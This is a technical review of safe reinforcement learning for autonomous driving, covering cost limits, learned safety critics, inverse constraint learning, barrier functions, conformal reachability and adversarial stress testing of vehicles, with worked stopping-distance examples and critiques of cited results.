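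Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change*, applied constrained learning to a single vehicle on a simulated two-lane road. The vehicle paid a cost of 1 for every tenth of a second in which its time to collision with the car ahead or behind was below 2.7 seconds, and the limit was zero. They compared it with a learner that had no cost limit but lost 200 points of reward for a collision:

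| Vehicles per km | Collision rate with cost limit | Collision rate without cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 (as in training) | 0% | 1% |
| 18 | 0.75% | 2.5% |

Each rate comes from 400 episodes, so the second row compares zero collisions with four, and the third compares three with ten. A vehicle that crashes in 0.7% of episodes would still have a 6% chance of completing 400 without a crash. The constrained learner received more information, since its cost signaled near misses, while the other learner received its 200-point penalty only on impact. The experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the extra information.

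The cost in this experiment also depends on how the designers defined "unsafe". Under that definition, pulling out 10 m in front of a car travelling at the same speed has zero cost, because the gap is not closing.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested several cost functions in a driving simulator. A cost based on time to collision sped up early learning but led to worse final results. When a collision had a higher cost than leaving the road, the vehicle learned to drive off the road to avoid collisions. The final design assigned the same cost of 10 to crashing, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side.

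The limit was an average cost of 0.01 per episode, or one collision or road departure in 1,000 episodes. In the overtaking task, the vehicle collided or left the road 1,665 times during training. In 2,000 test runs, where the limit would have allowed two such events, the trained policy had 99 collisions and left the road four times. Another method had 97 collisions but ran out of time in 887 runs, which never happened with the new method.

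Li and colleagues attribute the poor overtaking results to the simulator, where other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, in which case no policy could have met the limit.

A limit close to zero is also hard to learn. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, explain that the cost signal becomes rarer as the policy improves. A vehicle that crashes in one episode out of 1,000 needs about 1,000 episodes to produce each new example of a crash.

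The multiplier λ keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, and the policy updates grow with it. According to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, this often makes training unstable. If the limit is zero, the measured cost can never be below it, so the standard update can never lower λ.

Yang and colleagues train CAVs to follow a planned path without hitting anything, and they replace the weighted sum with a maximum:

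minimise: max(worst safety violation, tracking cost − z)

Here z is a budget for deviations from the path. Training compares the safety violation with the deviation beyond this budget and reduces whichever is larger. A second step looks for the smallest z at which neither term is above zero. No weight can grow out of control, and the safety term measures the worst moment of the drive instead of an average. Training was more stable than with Lagrangian methods, and the tests included lane changes. The designers still had to supply a function that measures how close the vehicle is to road edges and obstacles.

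### Collisions as training examples

A cost influences what the policy learns, but it does not block a dangerous action while the vehicle is driving. Recovery RL, the fourth method in Lenka and Bouroche's review, learns such a check from examples of violations. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

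Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

The term c_k is 1 if the violation happens k steps from now and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first violation, so at most one term can be 1. With γ = 1, the sum is the probability that a violation ever happens. The network learns it step by step from the recursive form

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected Q_risk(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if s is already a violation, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A threshold ε then determines which of two policies acts:

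- If Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, the vehicle carries out the action that the task policy proposes.
- Otherwise, a recovery policy takes over, which has learned to choose actions with low Q_risk.

The discount factor γ determines how early the recovery policy takes over. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is certain to hit a stationary obstacle under its current policy, the program decides five times per second, and the threshold ε is 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the critic's value first exceeds 0.2 about 15 steps before impact, when the obstacle is 90 m away. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop, so it can still avoid the obstacle. With γ = 0.8, the value exceeds the threshold only seven steps before impact, when the obstacle is 42 m away and the car can no longer stop in time.

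The critic estimates risk under the policies currently driving, including the recovery policy, so some states it rates as risky may be safe for a better controller.

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the agent started to learn its task. For the navigation tasks, they produced these violations by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Leaving out this early training did much more harm than leaving out later updates.

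The method was tested on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid small printed obstacles, but not on traffic. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method in simulation, and three times as high on the real robot. Violations still happened, and the method has no formal guarantee of safety. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to escape.

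Lenka and Bouroche's table correctly lists information about unsafe states and a recovery policy as requirements of this method, but neither rules it out for simulated lane changing. The method needs only a label for each recorded step, not a formula for the constraint, and the simulator already reports collisions. Untrained CAVs would supply plenty of examples. The recovery policy is learned during training. The harder problem would be several CAVs learning at once, because the critic's estimates go out of date whenever a neighbour's policy changes.

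### Crashing to learn what a crash is

A safety constraint is supposed to prevent crashes while the vehicle learns, but a vehicle that learns the constraint from collisions has to crash first. Thananjeyan and colleagues accept that their method requires constraint violations. They argue that people can produce a small number of them under supervision, so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled ones later.

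Engineers cannot let vehicles crash on a motorway, even under supervision, but simulated crashes harm nobody. The 1,665 accidents in the overtaking experiment used only computing time. If engineers learn the constraint in simulation and only then use it on the road, the objection to learning from crashes no longer applies to the training itself.

The learned constraint may not be right for real traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes 8 m ahead of a car that is 5 m/s faster. In highway-env, the simulated car behind immediately brakes at 6 m/s² and closes only 2.1 m of the gap before the speeds match. A human driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds closes 7.5 m before braking, and then hits the ego vehicle. A critic trained on the simulated drivers would assign this lane change a risk close to zero.

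The labels can also be wrong about what is safe on a real road. Highway-env does not end an episode when two HDVs collide, so a critic trained on the ego vehicle's own crashes would treat a lane change that causes a pile-up behind the vehicle as safe. The critic would also have no examples of accidents the simulator never produces, such as those caused by a burst tyre. A deliberate search for rare collisions can add examples, but only of events the simulator can represent.

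Engineers could correct these errors by updating the critic with data from the road. But the most informative data would be real collisions, so the objection applies again.

### Predicting the steps until a violation

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) used scenarios recorded in real traffic from two large datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. They replayed these scenarios in a simulator where the surrounding vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The roads and traffic came from recordings, but the crashes were still simulated.

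Their agents use a second network that predicts how many steps remain until the next violation (a collision or a departure from the road). To train it, the program goes backwards through each finished drive and labels every state with the number of steps to the next violation, up to 60. The network outputs a probability for each two-step interval, and the program adds these probabilities to the agent's observation. The agent has to learn how to use the predictions, which don't block any action.

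Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the prediction to five constrained learning algorithms. They trained on 5,000 scenarios from each collection and tested on 1,000 others. A collision or a departure from the road cost 2 points. The table shows the average cost per scenario and the share of successful drives, without and then with the prediction:

| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
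|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons, but success also improved in only four of those. P3O was the only algorithm that improved on both measures in both collections. With TRPO-PID on nuPlan, the agent reached its destination more often, but its cost doubled. For comparison, a replay of the recorded human drivers had an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan.

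Keswani and Bhattacharyya report large effect sizes (r above 0.5) for the statistically significant improvements, with r = 0.65–0.86 for success and 0.70–0.83 for cost. They calculate r by dividing a test statistic by the square root of the sample size. For PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo, they give r = 0.85 for a rise in success from 81% to 90%, a net gain of 90 scenarios out of 1,000. If all 1,000 scenarios count towards the sample size, r can be at most 0.30 for that gain. A value of 0.85 would make sense if they counted only the scenarios in which the two agents had different outcomes. It would then mean that the agent with the prediction did better in most of those scenarios, but it would not show that the prediction changed most drives.

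The tests also compare trained agents across scenarios, so they do not show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

The prediction helped most clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the distance sensors. Even at low noise levels, the cost of CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, but it stayed below 3 with the prediction. They tested only one simple kind of noise, which differs from what rain or fog does to a sensor.

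They also tested each agent on the collection it had not trained on. The prediction lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms when agents moved from Waymo to nuPlan, but for only two in the other direction. Waymo's scenarios contain more vehicles and junctions, which may explain why training on them transferred better.

### Safe driving as the only data

Recordings of real traffic contain few collisions but a great deal of safe driving. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraint from that alone. The idea is that if a driver could have gained by entering a state and never did, the state is probably forbidden. The designer supplies the demonstrations and a reward function that describes what the drivers wanted, such as reaching their destination quickly. The program then repeats two steps:

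1. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the present constraint. At first there is none, so the policy takes every shortcut.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the drivers' states. States that the policy visits and the drivers avoid become forbidden.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a constraint learned from data is the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable. This set is larger than the failure set itself, such as the places where obstacles stand.

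In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s with an occupied lane beside it needs 56 m to stop before a stationary car. At 50 m it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision, so a competent driver never gets that close at that speed. Avoiding the collision requires exactly the same driving as avoiding every state that leads to it, so a learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of the two the driver had in mind.

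The second part of the proof concerns the classifier. The best possible one gives each state the value

c(s) = log(how often the policy visits s / how often the drivers visit s)

This value is infinite in states that the policy visits but the drivers never do. If the unconstrained policy visits every state at least occasionally, and the drivers visit every state from which they can still avoid a failure, the states with infinite values are exactly the backward reachable tube.

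Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle and whose state consisted of three numbers. They used about 200 demonstrations and compared the learned constraint with an exact solution on a grid of eight million cells. The two were similar, but the learned constraint had errors where demonstrations were scarce. With the same obstacle, a vehicle that could turn and change speed only slowly had a larger forbidden region than an agile one.

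Real drivers do not visit every safe state. Hardly anyone drives at 15 m/s on an empty motorway, so a program could classify this as forbidden. More demonstrations with different destinations help, but if the reward function leaves out comfort or habit, the program will still treat some preferences as constraints.

Treating an unsafe state as safe is more dangerous than the opposite error. Many drivers follow 10 m behind a car at 30 m/s and arrive safely because the car ahead does not brake hard. If the recordings contain such driving and no emergency braking, the program learns to treat the gap as safe. The learned constraint therefore depends on the traffic in the recordings as well as on the vehicle.

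Inverse constraint learning involves simulated crashes but no real ones. In its first round, the program trains a policy with no constraint, and that policy has to enter the forbidden states in simulation.

### The same constraint on a van with weaker brakes

Suppose the demonstrations come from cars that brake at 8 m/s². For a stationary obstacle with no room to swerve, the program ideally learns that a state is unsafe if

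gap < v²/16

An engineer then installs this constraint in a loaded van that brakes at only 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/10, or 90 m at 30 m/s. If a supervisor waits until the van reaches the learned boundary, 56 m from the obstacle, and then brakes fully, the van hits the obstacle at 18.4 m/s (66 km/h). At any initial speed, the van hits the obstacle at 61% of that speed.

The result is different if the engineer uses the constraint to train a new policy for the van, which is the case Qadri and colleagues analyse. The policy must keep the van out of the whole learned region, and because it trains with the van's own brakes, it learns how early to brake. A van that starts braking 90 m away always has a gap of v²/10 left, which is more than v²/16, so it stays outside the region and stops in time. In this example, the borrowed constraint causes neither a collision nor unnecessary caution.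 In general, it can make a less agile vehicle too cautious, because the vehicle has to avoid states that lead to the learned region as well as states that lead to a crash.

Applying the van's constraint to the car always restricts the car's movement more than necessary. At 30 m/s, the car would have to stay 90 m from the obstacle when 56 m would be enough.

Retraining works for the brakes because an engineer can measure them. The reactions of other drivers are harder to replace in the simulator. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls in ahead of a car that is 10 m/s faster. If drivers in the recordings brake at 4 m/s² to make room, a gap of 12.5 m is enough, but in a city where they brake at 2 m/s², the gap must be 25 m. A policy retrained in a simulator whose drivers still brake at 4 m/s² would not learn to leave the larger gap.

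Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For the car and the van, these are the states forbidden to the car. Adding more agile vehicles would shrink this set further towards the obstacle itself, which is the same for every vehicle. An engineer could then calculate the unsafe states for any new vehicle from the obstacle and that vehicle's dynamics.

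### Barrier functions learned as neural networks

A CBF needs a function h that is non-negative on the safe set, and designers usually write it by hand. A neural network can take its place if training makes it meet three conditions at a large number of sampled states:

- h is non-negative at states labelled safe.
- h is negative at states labelled unsafe.
- At every safe state, the vehicle has an available input that keeps the rate of change of h at or above −α(h).

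Demonstrations or simulated crashes can supply the labels. The third condition requires a model of how the vehicle and its surroundings respond to each input. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Robey and colleagues learned barrier functions from expert trajectories for systems with known dynamics. Yang and colleagues criticise barrier methods for relying on accurate models of the vehicle and its environment.

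A network that meets the conditions at the sampled states may still violate them between those states. If the network places the boundary for a stationary obstacle 3 m too close, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from that boundary hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). Some programs can prove properties of a network for all states in a region, but Ma, Kantaros and colleagues note in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) that barrier functions are hard to construct or verify for large systems.

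Hu and colleagues use a looser kind of barrier that does not require a given model. Several networks learn to predict the next state and its cost, including how other drivers respond to the ego vehicle. Where the networks disagree or predict a wide range of outcomes, the program treats the surrounding vehicles as closer than predicted. A further network, the barrier policy, determines how much closer:

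adjusted distance = max(predicted distance − b × uncertainty × random factor, 0)

The output b lies between 0 and 1, and the random factor varies the size of the correction. A car that the networks predict will be 12 m away might count as 10 m away. In the tests, the method had fewer collisions than other learning methods and human drivers.

The system limits the expected risk, which again is an average. Despite its name, the barrier policy does not enforce the third condition above, so it does not guarantee that the vehicle stays in a safe set. The system also depends on the networks being uncertain when they are wrong. If every recorded driver made room, all the networks may confidently predict that the next driver will too.

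### Reachability with measured prediction errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a margin with a known reliability. Suppose a model predicts where the new follower will be two seconds after a lane change, and an engineer compares its predictions with 1,000 recorded lane changes. The engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 901st, say 4 m. In a new lane change, the follower will be within 4 m of the predicted position with a probability of at least 90%.

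Statisticians call this guarantee distribution-free because the errors may follow any distribution. But the new lane change must come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the recordings come from German motorways, the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to lane changes in a city in another country.

Ma and colleagues combine such margins with reachability analysis:

1. A network learns to predict the next state from the present state and action.
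2. The program measures the prediction errors on separate trajectories and calculates a margin for each step.
3. From a given starting state, it predicts the path under the learned policy and surrounds it with the margins.
4. If this region never touches an unsafe state over K steps, the starting state passes.
5. The program repeats the test for N random starting states.

If a share p of the starting states pass, the probability that a new drive stays safe for K steps is at least

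(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here α is the share of paths that may leave their margins, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Ma and colleagues set α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every starting state passes, the guaranteed probability is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. The vehicle may be much safer, but the calculation does not prove it. To guarantee fewer than one unsafe drive in a million, an engineer would need more than a million trajectories to measure the errors and more than seven trillion starting states.

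The theorem assumes that the 90% reliability holds for each starting state, but conformal prediction normally guarantees it only on average across them. If an engineer drops this assumption and subtracts the 10% instead of multiplying by 0.9, the bound changes by less than one percentage point when every state passes.

Ma and colleagues also use the margins during training, so that the policy learns to stay where the program can prove it safe. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the method guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five methods they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In some drone tasks, two other methods had equally long guarantees, but only because the drone had learned to hover in place.

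One test was lane following with no other vehicles. The vehicle started at 2.4–3.6 m/s and had to stay within 0.7 m of the lane centre, with a heading error of no more than 45 degrees. The designers supplied these limits, so the program had to determine only whether the policy would reach an unsafe state, not which states were unsafe.

In traffic, the designer could define unsafe states by the distance to other vehicles, and the measured errors could replace an assumed limit on how hard a driver brakes. The method would still require the exact state of every relevant vehicle, which Ma and colleagues name as an important open problem. The errors would also depend on the policy that produced the trajectories. If the ego vehicle later learns to pull into smaller gaps, the drivers behind it will face situations that the measurements did not cover, and the designer will have to measure the errors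 again.

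## Searching for unsafe states that the constraints miss

A safety constraint may miss dangerous states whether a designer writes it or a program learns it from data. The usual check is to let the vehicle drive in simulated traffic and count the crashes. Cars with the Hybrid Safety Shield (HSS), for example, had no crashes in 100 test episodes.

### What a crash-free test proves

A vehicle that crashes in 3% of episodes still has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of completing 100 episodes without a crash. At 95% confidence, a crash-free test of this length is therefore compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%. Statisticians call the general form the rule of three:

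highest compatible crash rate ≈ 3 / number of crash-free episodes

To show that a vehicle crashes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, a designer needs 30,000 episodes without a crash. If one crash occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that average drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles. An episode of 40 seconds at 25 m/s covers 1 km, so a designer would need about 2.5 million crash-free episodes to show that a vehicle crashes no more often than these drivers.

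The rule also assumes that the episodes are independent and that the test traffic resembles the traffic the vehicle will meet later. The HSS tests contained no human drivers, so even a million crash-free episodes of that kind would not show how the shield performs around human drivers.

### Why random traffic rarely contains the dangerous cases

Feng, Sun and colleagues built simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving and let an automated vehicle drive 400 m at a time. It crashed about 37 times in 234 million drives, or about once in every 6.3 million.

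*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains why this rarity also makes learning difficult. To improve a neural network, a training program estimates how a small change in the network would affect the result, and averages this estimate over many samples. If only one sample in a million is safety-critical, the others add little but noise to the average. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times as large with all samples as with only the critical ones.

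A program needs to train on near misses as well as crashes so that it can learn which actions helped avoid a crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) likewise finds that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and that near misses make the estimates more precise.

Longer tests may not help at all when simulated drivers follow the IDM and MOBIL models. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that car-following and lane-changing models cannot generate realistic safety-critical events, because their designers built them for traffic without crashes. For example, if a model does not include drivers looking away from the road, running more episodes will not produce that behavior.

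### Training the traffic to cause a crash

Adaptive stress testing replaces random traffic with a learning adversary. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure and applies it to a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

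1. The designer supplies a simulator and defines the failure, here any collision with a pedestrian.
2. At each step, the adversary chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how large the errors in the car's sensors are.
3. The simulator moves everyone forward. It reports whether a collision has happened and how unusual the adversary's choices were.
4. The adversary loses a few points for each unusual choice. If the time runs out without a collision, it loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian.
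5. Reinforcement learning improves the adversary over many episodes.

The large penalty steers the adversary toward collisions, and the small ones make it favor likely collisions over far-fetched ones. The adversary needs no information about how the car makes decisions. For a lane change, it could instead control the new follower's acceleration and the delays in the radio messages.

In one scenario, the search revealed a real flaw in the car, which did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped onto the road and so had too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing range beyond the kerb.

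They also compared deep reinforcement learning with a tree search, which tries out branching sequences of actions. They write that the learning method needed less than 1% as many simulation steps. Their figures support this for two scenarios, in one of which the learning method needed 800,000 steps and the tree search 491 million. In the scenario that revealed the flaw, however, the learning method needed 43% as many steps, 800,000 against 1.85 million.

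A search of this kind shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen on the road. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) trains a simulated pedestrian to come closer to the car than the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), then calculates the share of scenarios in which the car met its specification. That share depends on how long the pedestrian has trained, since a better-trained pedestrian causes more failures. It also depends on what the pedestrian is allowed to do, and in this study it can move at up to 10 m/s, the speed of a sprinter.

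### Learning from the critical moments

Dense reinforcement learning also trains an adversary, but it can recover the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. From recordings, they estimate how likely each manoeuvre is in each situation. The surrounding vehicles normally choose their manoeuvres with these probabilities.
2. A neural network decides when one of these vehicles should do something dangerous, and with what probability.
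3. For each moment, the program estimates the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second. It deletes the moments without risk from the training data and joins the remaining ones together.
4. The result of each episode then affects only what the network learns about these critical moments.
5. In the final test, the program weights each crash by how likely the same sequence of events would have been in ordinary traffic.

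For example, a driver might make a dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 drives in ordinary traffic but once in 10 drives in the test. Each crash that follows such a cut-in is then weighted as one thousandth of a crash. If the vehicle has 50 of these crashes in 10,000 test drives, the estimated rate in ordinary traffic is 5 per million drives.

In an experiment that aimed only to cause crashes, deleting the non-critical moments removed 99.3% of the data. Dense reinforcement learning learned to raise the crash rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

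Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives of 400 m in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng, Sun and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

The weighting corrects for the adversary, but not for errors in the model of ordinary traffic. If that model gives a dangerous manoeuvre zero probability, any crash the manoeuvre causes has zero weight and does not affect the estimate.

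*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method with a simulator that can also add roadworks, cyclists and inattentive drivers. For example, a driver who comes within 20 m of a vehicle travelling at least 5 m/s slower may fail to react. Dense reinforcement learning adjusts how often such events occur.

Researchers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and found a sequence of events that a list of single hazards would probably miss. A car cut in, and the automated vehicle braked to a stop. When the road cleared, it accelerated very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. The automated vehicle had not hit anyone, but a quicker restart might have prevented the crash.

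From about 6,000 episodes, Sun and colleagues estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The real car in the 2023 track tests also ran Autoware, but the study's calculation for one track implies only about 1.4 crashes per million ordinary drives. The two figures are not directly comparable because the software versions and simulators differed. Still, such a large gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the test setup.

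### Collisions that nobody could avoid

An adversary rewarded for any collision will often cause one that the vehicle could not have prevented. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of their three scenarios and noted that the car's designer could not learn from these collisions what to improve.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found the same problem in a test with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures the search returned, a pedestrian moved too close to a car, typically one that had already stopped. When they rewarded the adversary for failures unlike its earlier ones, it returned 15 failures of the original kind, 4 in which the car braked too little, and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first.

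In another experiment, a collision counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules beforehand. The search then found cases such as a car failing to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor errors. But a designer who already uses RSS as the constraint can't find its gaps this way, because the search ignores every collision in which the car obeyed the rules.

Several recent papers test directly whether the vehicle could have avoided the collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before impact. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any checked moment, the vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to the side or

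clear distance ahead > v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m

The formula is the stopping distance when braking at 6.5 m/s², plus a margin. It is easy to compute, but looking back only two seconds before impact is too short at motorway speed. A car that drives into a stationary queue at 30 m/s without braking, and with no room to swerve, is 60 m away two seconds before impact. The formula requires 70.7 m, so the collision counts as unavoidable even if the queue was in view for ten seconds. The paper treats the result only as weak evidence that the driving system has a correctable fault.

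*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a definition closer to that of an inevitable collision state. The ego vehicle continues its original actions until a reaction delay has passed. The scenario is avoidable if, from then on, some trajectory keeps the ego vehicle on the road and avoids contact with other vehicles, not counting collisions in which another vehicle hits it from behind.

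The program searches for this trajectory using the attacker's future path, which a driver would not know. In the earlier dilemma, where the neighbour might speed up or slow down, one of the two gaps is always open. The collision is therefore avoidable in hindsight, even though the ego vehicle could not have predicted which gap to choose. For this reason, the paper also checks whether a fixed braking response, which needs no knowledge of the future, would have prevented the collision.

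Another approach, used in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), is to replay each dangerous scenario with an expert controller in the ego vehicle and look for scenarios in which the expert avoids a collision. The expert's success proves that the original collision was avoidable, but its failure is weaker evidence that the collision was unavoidable, because a better controller might have succeeded.

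A designer who discards unavoidable collisions can miss gaps in a constraint. For example, the HSS headway rule lets a car at high speed follow too closely behind a leader with stronger brakes. If the leader brakes hard and the next lane is full, the car can no longer avoid a collision, so a test that starts at that moment labels the collision unavoidable. Yet a larger gap would have prevented it. The designer therefore has to check whether the car could have avoided the collision by driving differently before the emergency began.

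### From an unknown hazard to a new constraint

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers vehicles that become dangerous even though no part has failed. ISO (2022) names two causes: an incomplete specification and a system that does not perform well enough. For example, a headway rule that ignores differences in braking is an incomplete specification.

The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or safe. A scenario is unknown if the developers have not identified it, whereas Lenka and Bouroche used "unknown" for information that the learning program lacks. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a manufacturer has to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Engineers can test each known scenario, but they can only estimate the remaining risk from unknown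 ones, for instance with the rule of three.

A search turns unknown scenarios into known ones. Suppose a constraint allows a lane change whenever the new follower is at least 15 m behind. A search finds a collision with a follower who is 18 m behind, drives 10 m/s faster, reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². The follower closes 10 m while reacting and another 10 m while braking to match speeds, so the lane change needs a gap of more than 20 m.

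The designer could forbid this particular combination of gap and speed, but the next search would find a collision at 19 m. It is better to identify the condition that caused the crash, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. Here it is the closing speed Δv, and a rule that covers it is

gap ≥ Δv × 1 s + Δv² / (2 × 5 m/s²)

This requires 20 m for a follower who is 10 m/s faster but only 7.5 m for one who is 5 m/s faster, so the designer should keep the old 15 m limit as well. The designer can learn from the collision which quantity the constraint left out, but not how slowly a driver may react or how gently a driver may brake, and so still has to assume one second and 5 m/s².

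After the change, the designer has to repeat the tests, because a new constraint can cause new failures. For example, a car that waits longer for a gap may have to brake hard behind its slow leader, and the driver behind may then hit it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* allows for such repetition. Its contents list includes a step for updating the specification, and the standard also covers problems that appear after the vehicle is on the road.

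A designer can train the policy on the failures the search has found instead of changing the constraint. *From Attacks to Curricula* does this with scenarios that the expert controller can solve. The policy may then handle similar situations better, but the constraint still allows it to enter them.

### How simulated drivers behave before a crash

A search finds failures among simulated drivers, who may not behave like real ones. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared simulated crashes with crashes reconstructed from a large study of everyday driving. Real drivers braked harder and harder as the collision approached, but the vehicles in two earlier crash generators mostly kept accelerating towards the ego vehicle.

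Peng and colleagues built CrashSim, a crash generator that looks up a similar real crash and imitates its timing. They divided each crash into stages. The emergency response stage made up 32% of the real crashes, 22% of CrashSim's crashes and 12% of the crashes generated without real examples. The examples therefore brought CrashSim closer to reality, but its drivers still react too little. CrashSim also matched the real mix of crash types fairly well, partly because the real frequencies were one of its inputs.

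The difference affects which lane changes a search reports as dangerous. If a car pulls out 10 m ahead of a follower who is 5 m/s faster, a follower who keeps accelerating will hit it. One who reacts after a second and brakes at 4 m/s² closes only 8.1 m of the gap and avoids a collision. A designer who relies on the aggressive adversary would forbid a lane change that the second driver could handle. The drivers in highway-env brake at once, which can cause the opposite error of making a gap seem safe when it is too small for a real driver.

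Learning driver models from data does not necessarily solve the problem. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a separate driver model for each of 3,279 real lane changes, then simulated each model in the situation it was trained on. The simulated drivers crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. Newer models predict traffic much better, but the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that even the most accurate ones can behave unsafely or unrealistically when reacting to other vehicles. A model can predict recorded traffic well and still be wrong about how a driver would respond to a lane change that nobody in the recordings made.

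The results of *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) are more encouraging. Its simulated drivers have styles, such as tired or aggressive, and drove much like real drivers with the same style. The paper also matched simulated failures to three real crash reports. But the style comparison used general measures such as average acceleration, which reveal little about the last seconds before a crash. The three matches show that such accidents happen, but they don't show whether the simulator produces them at the right rate.

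*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds errors such as inattention to the simulated drivers and adjusts the error rates until the number, types and locations of crashes match five years of data from Michigan. This makes the overall crash rate realistic, but individual drivers may still not brake realistically in an emergency, because different reactions can produce the same crash statistics.

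### When a search finds no crashes

A search may find no unsafe states because the constraint has no gaps or because the search is poor. In the experiment by Feng, Sun and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to raise the crash rate, although dense reinforcement learning did so against the same vehicle. A designer who had tried only the ordinary method might have concluded that the vehicle was hard to crash into. The first search by Corso and colleagues missed two kinds of failure that their second search found.

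The rule of three does not apply to these searches because the adversary learns from one episode to the next, so the episodes are not independent samples of traffic. If 10,000 adversarial episodes pass without a crash, the designer cannot conclude that the crash rate is below 3 in 10,000, in the test or on the road.

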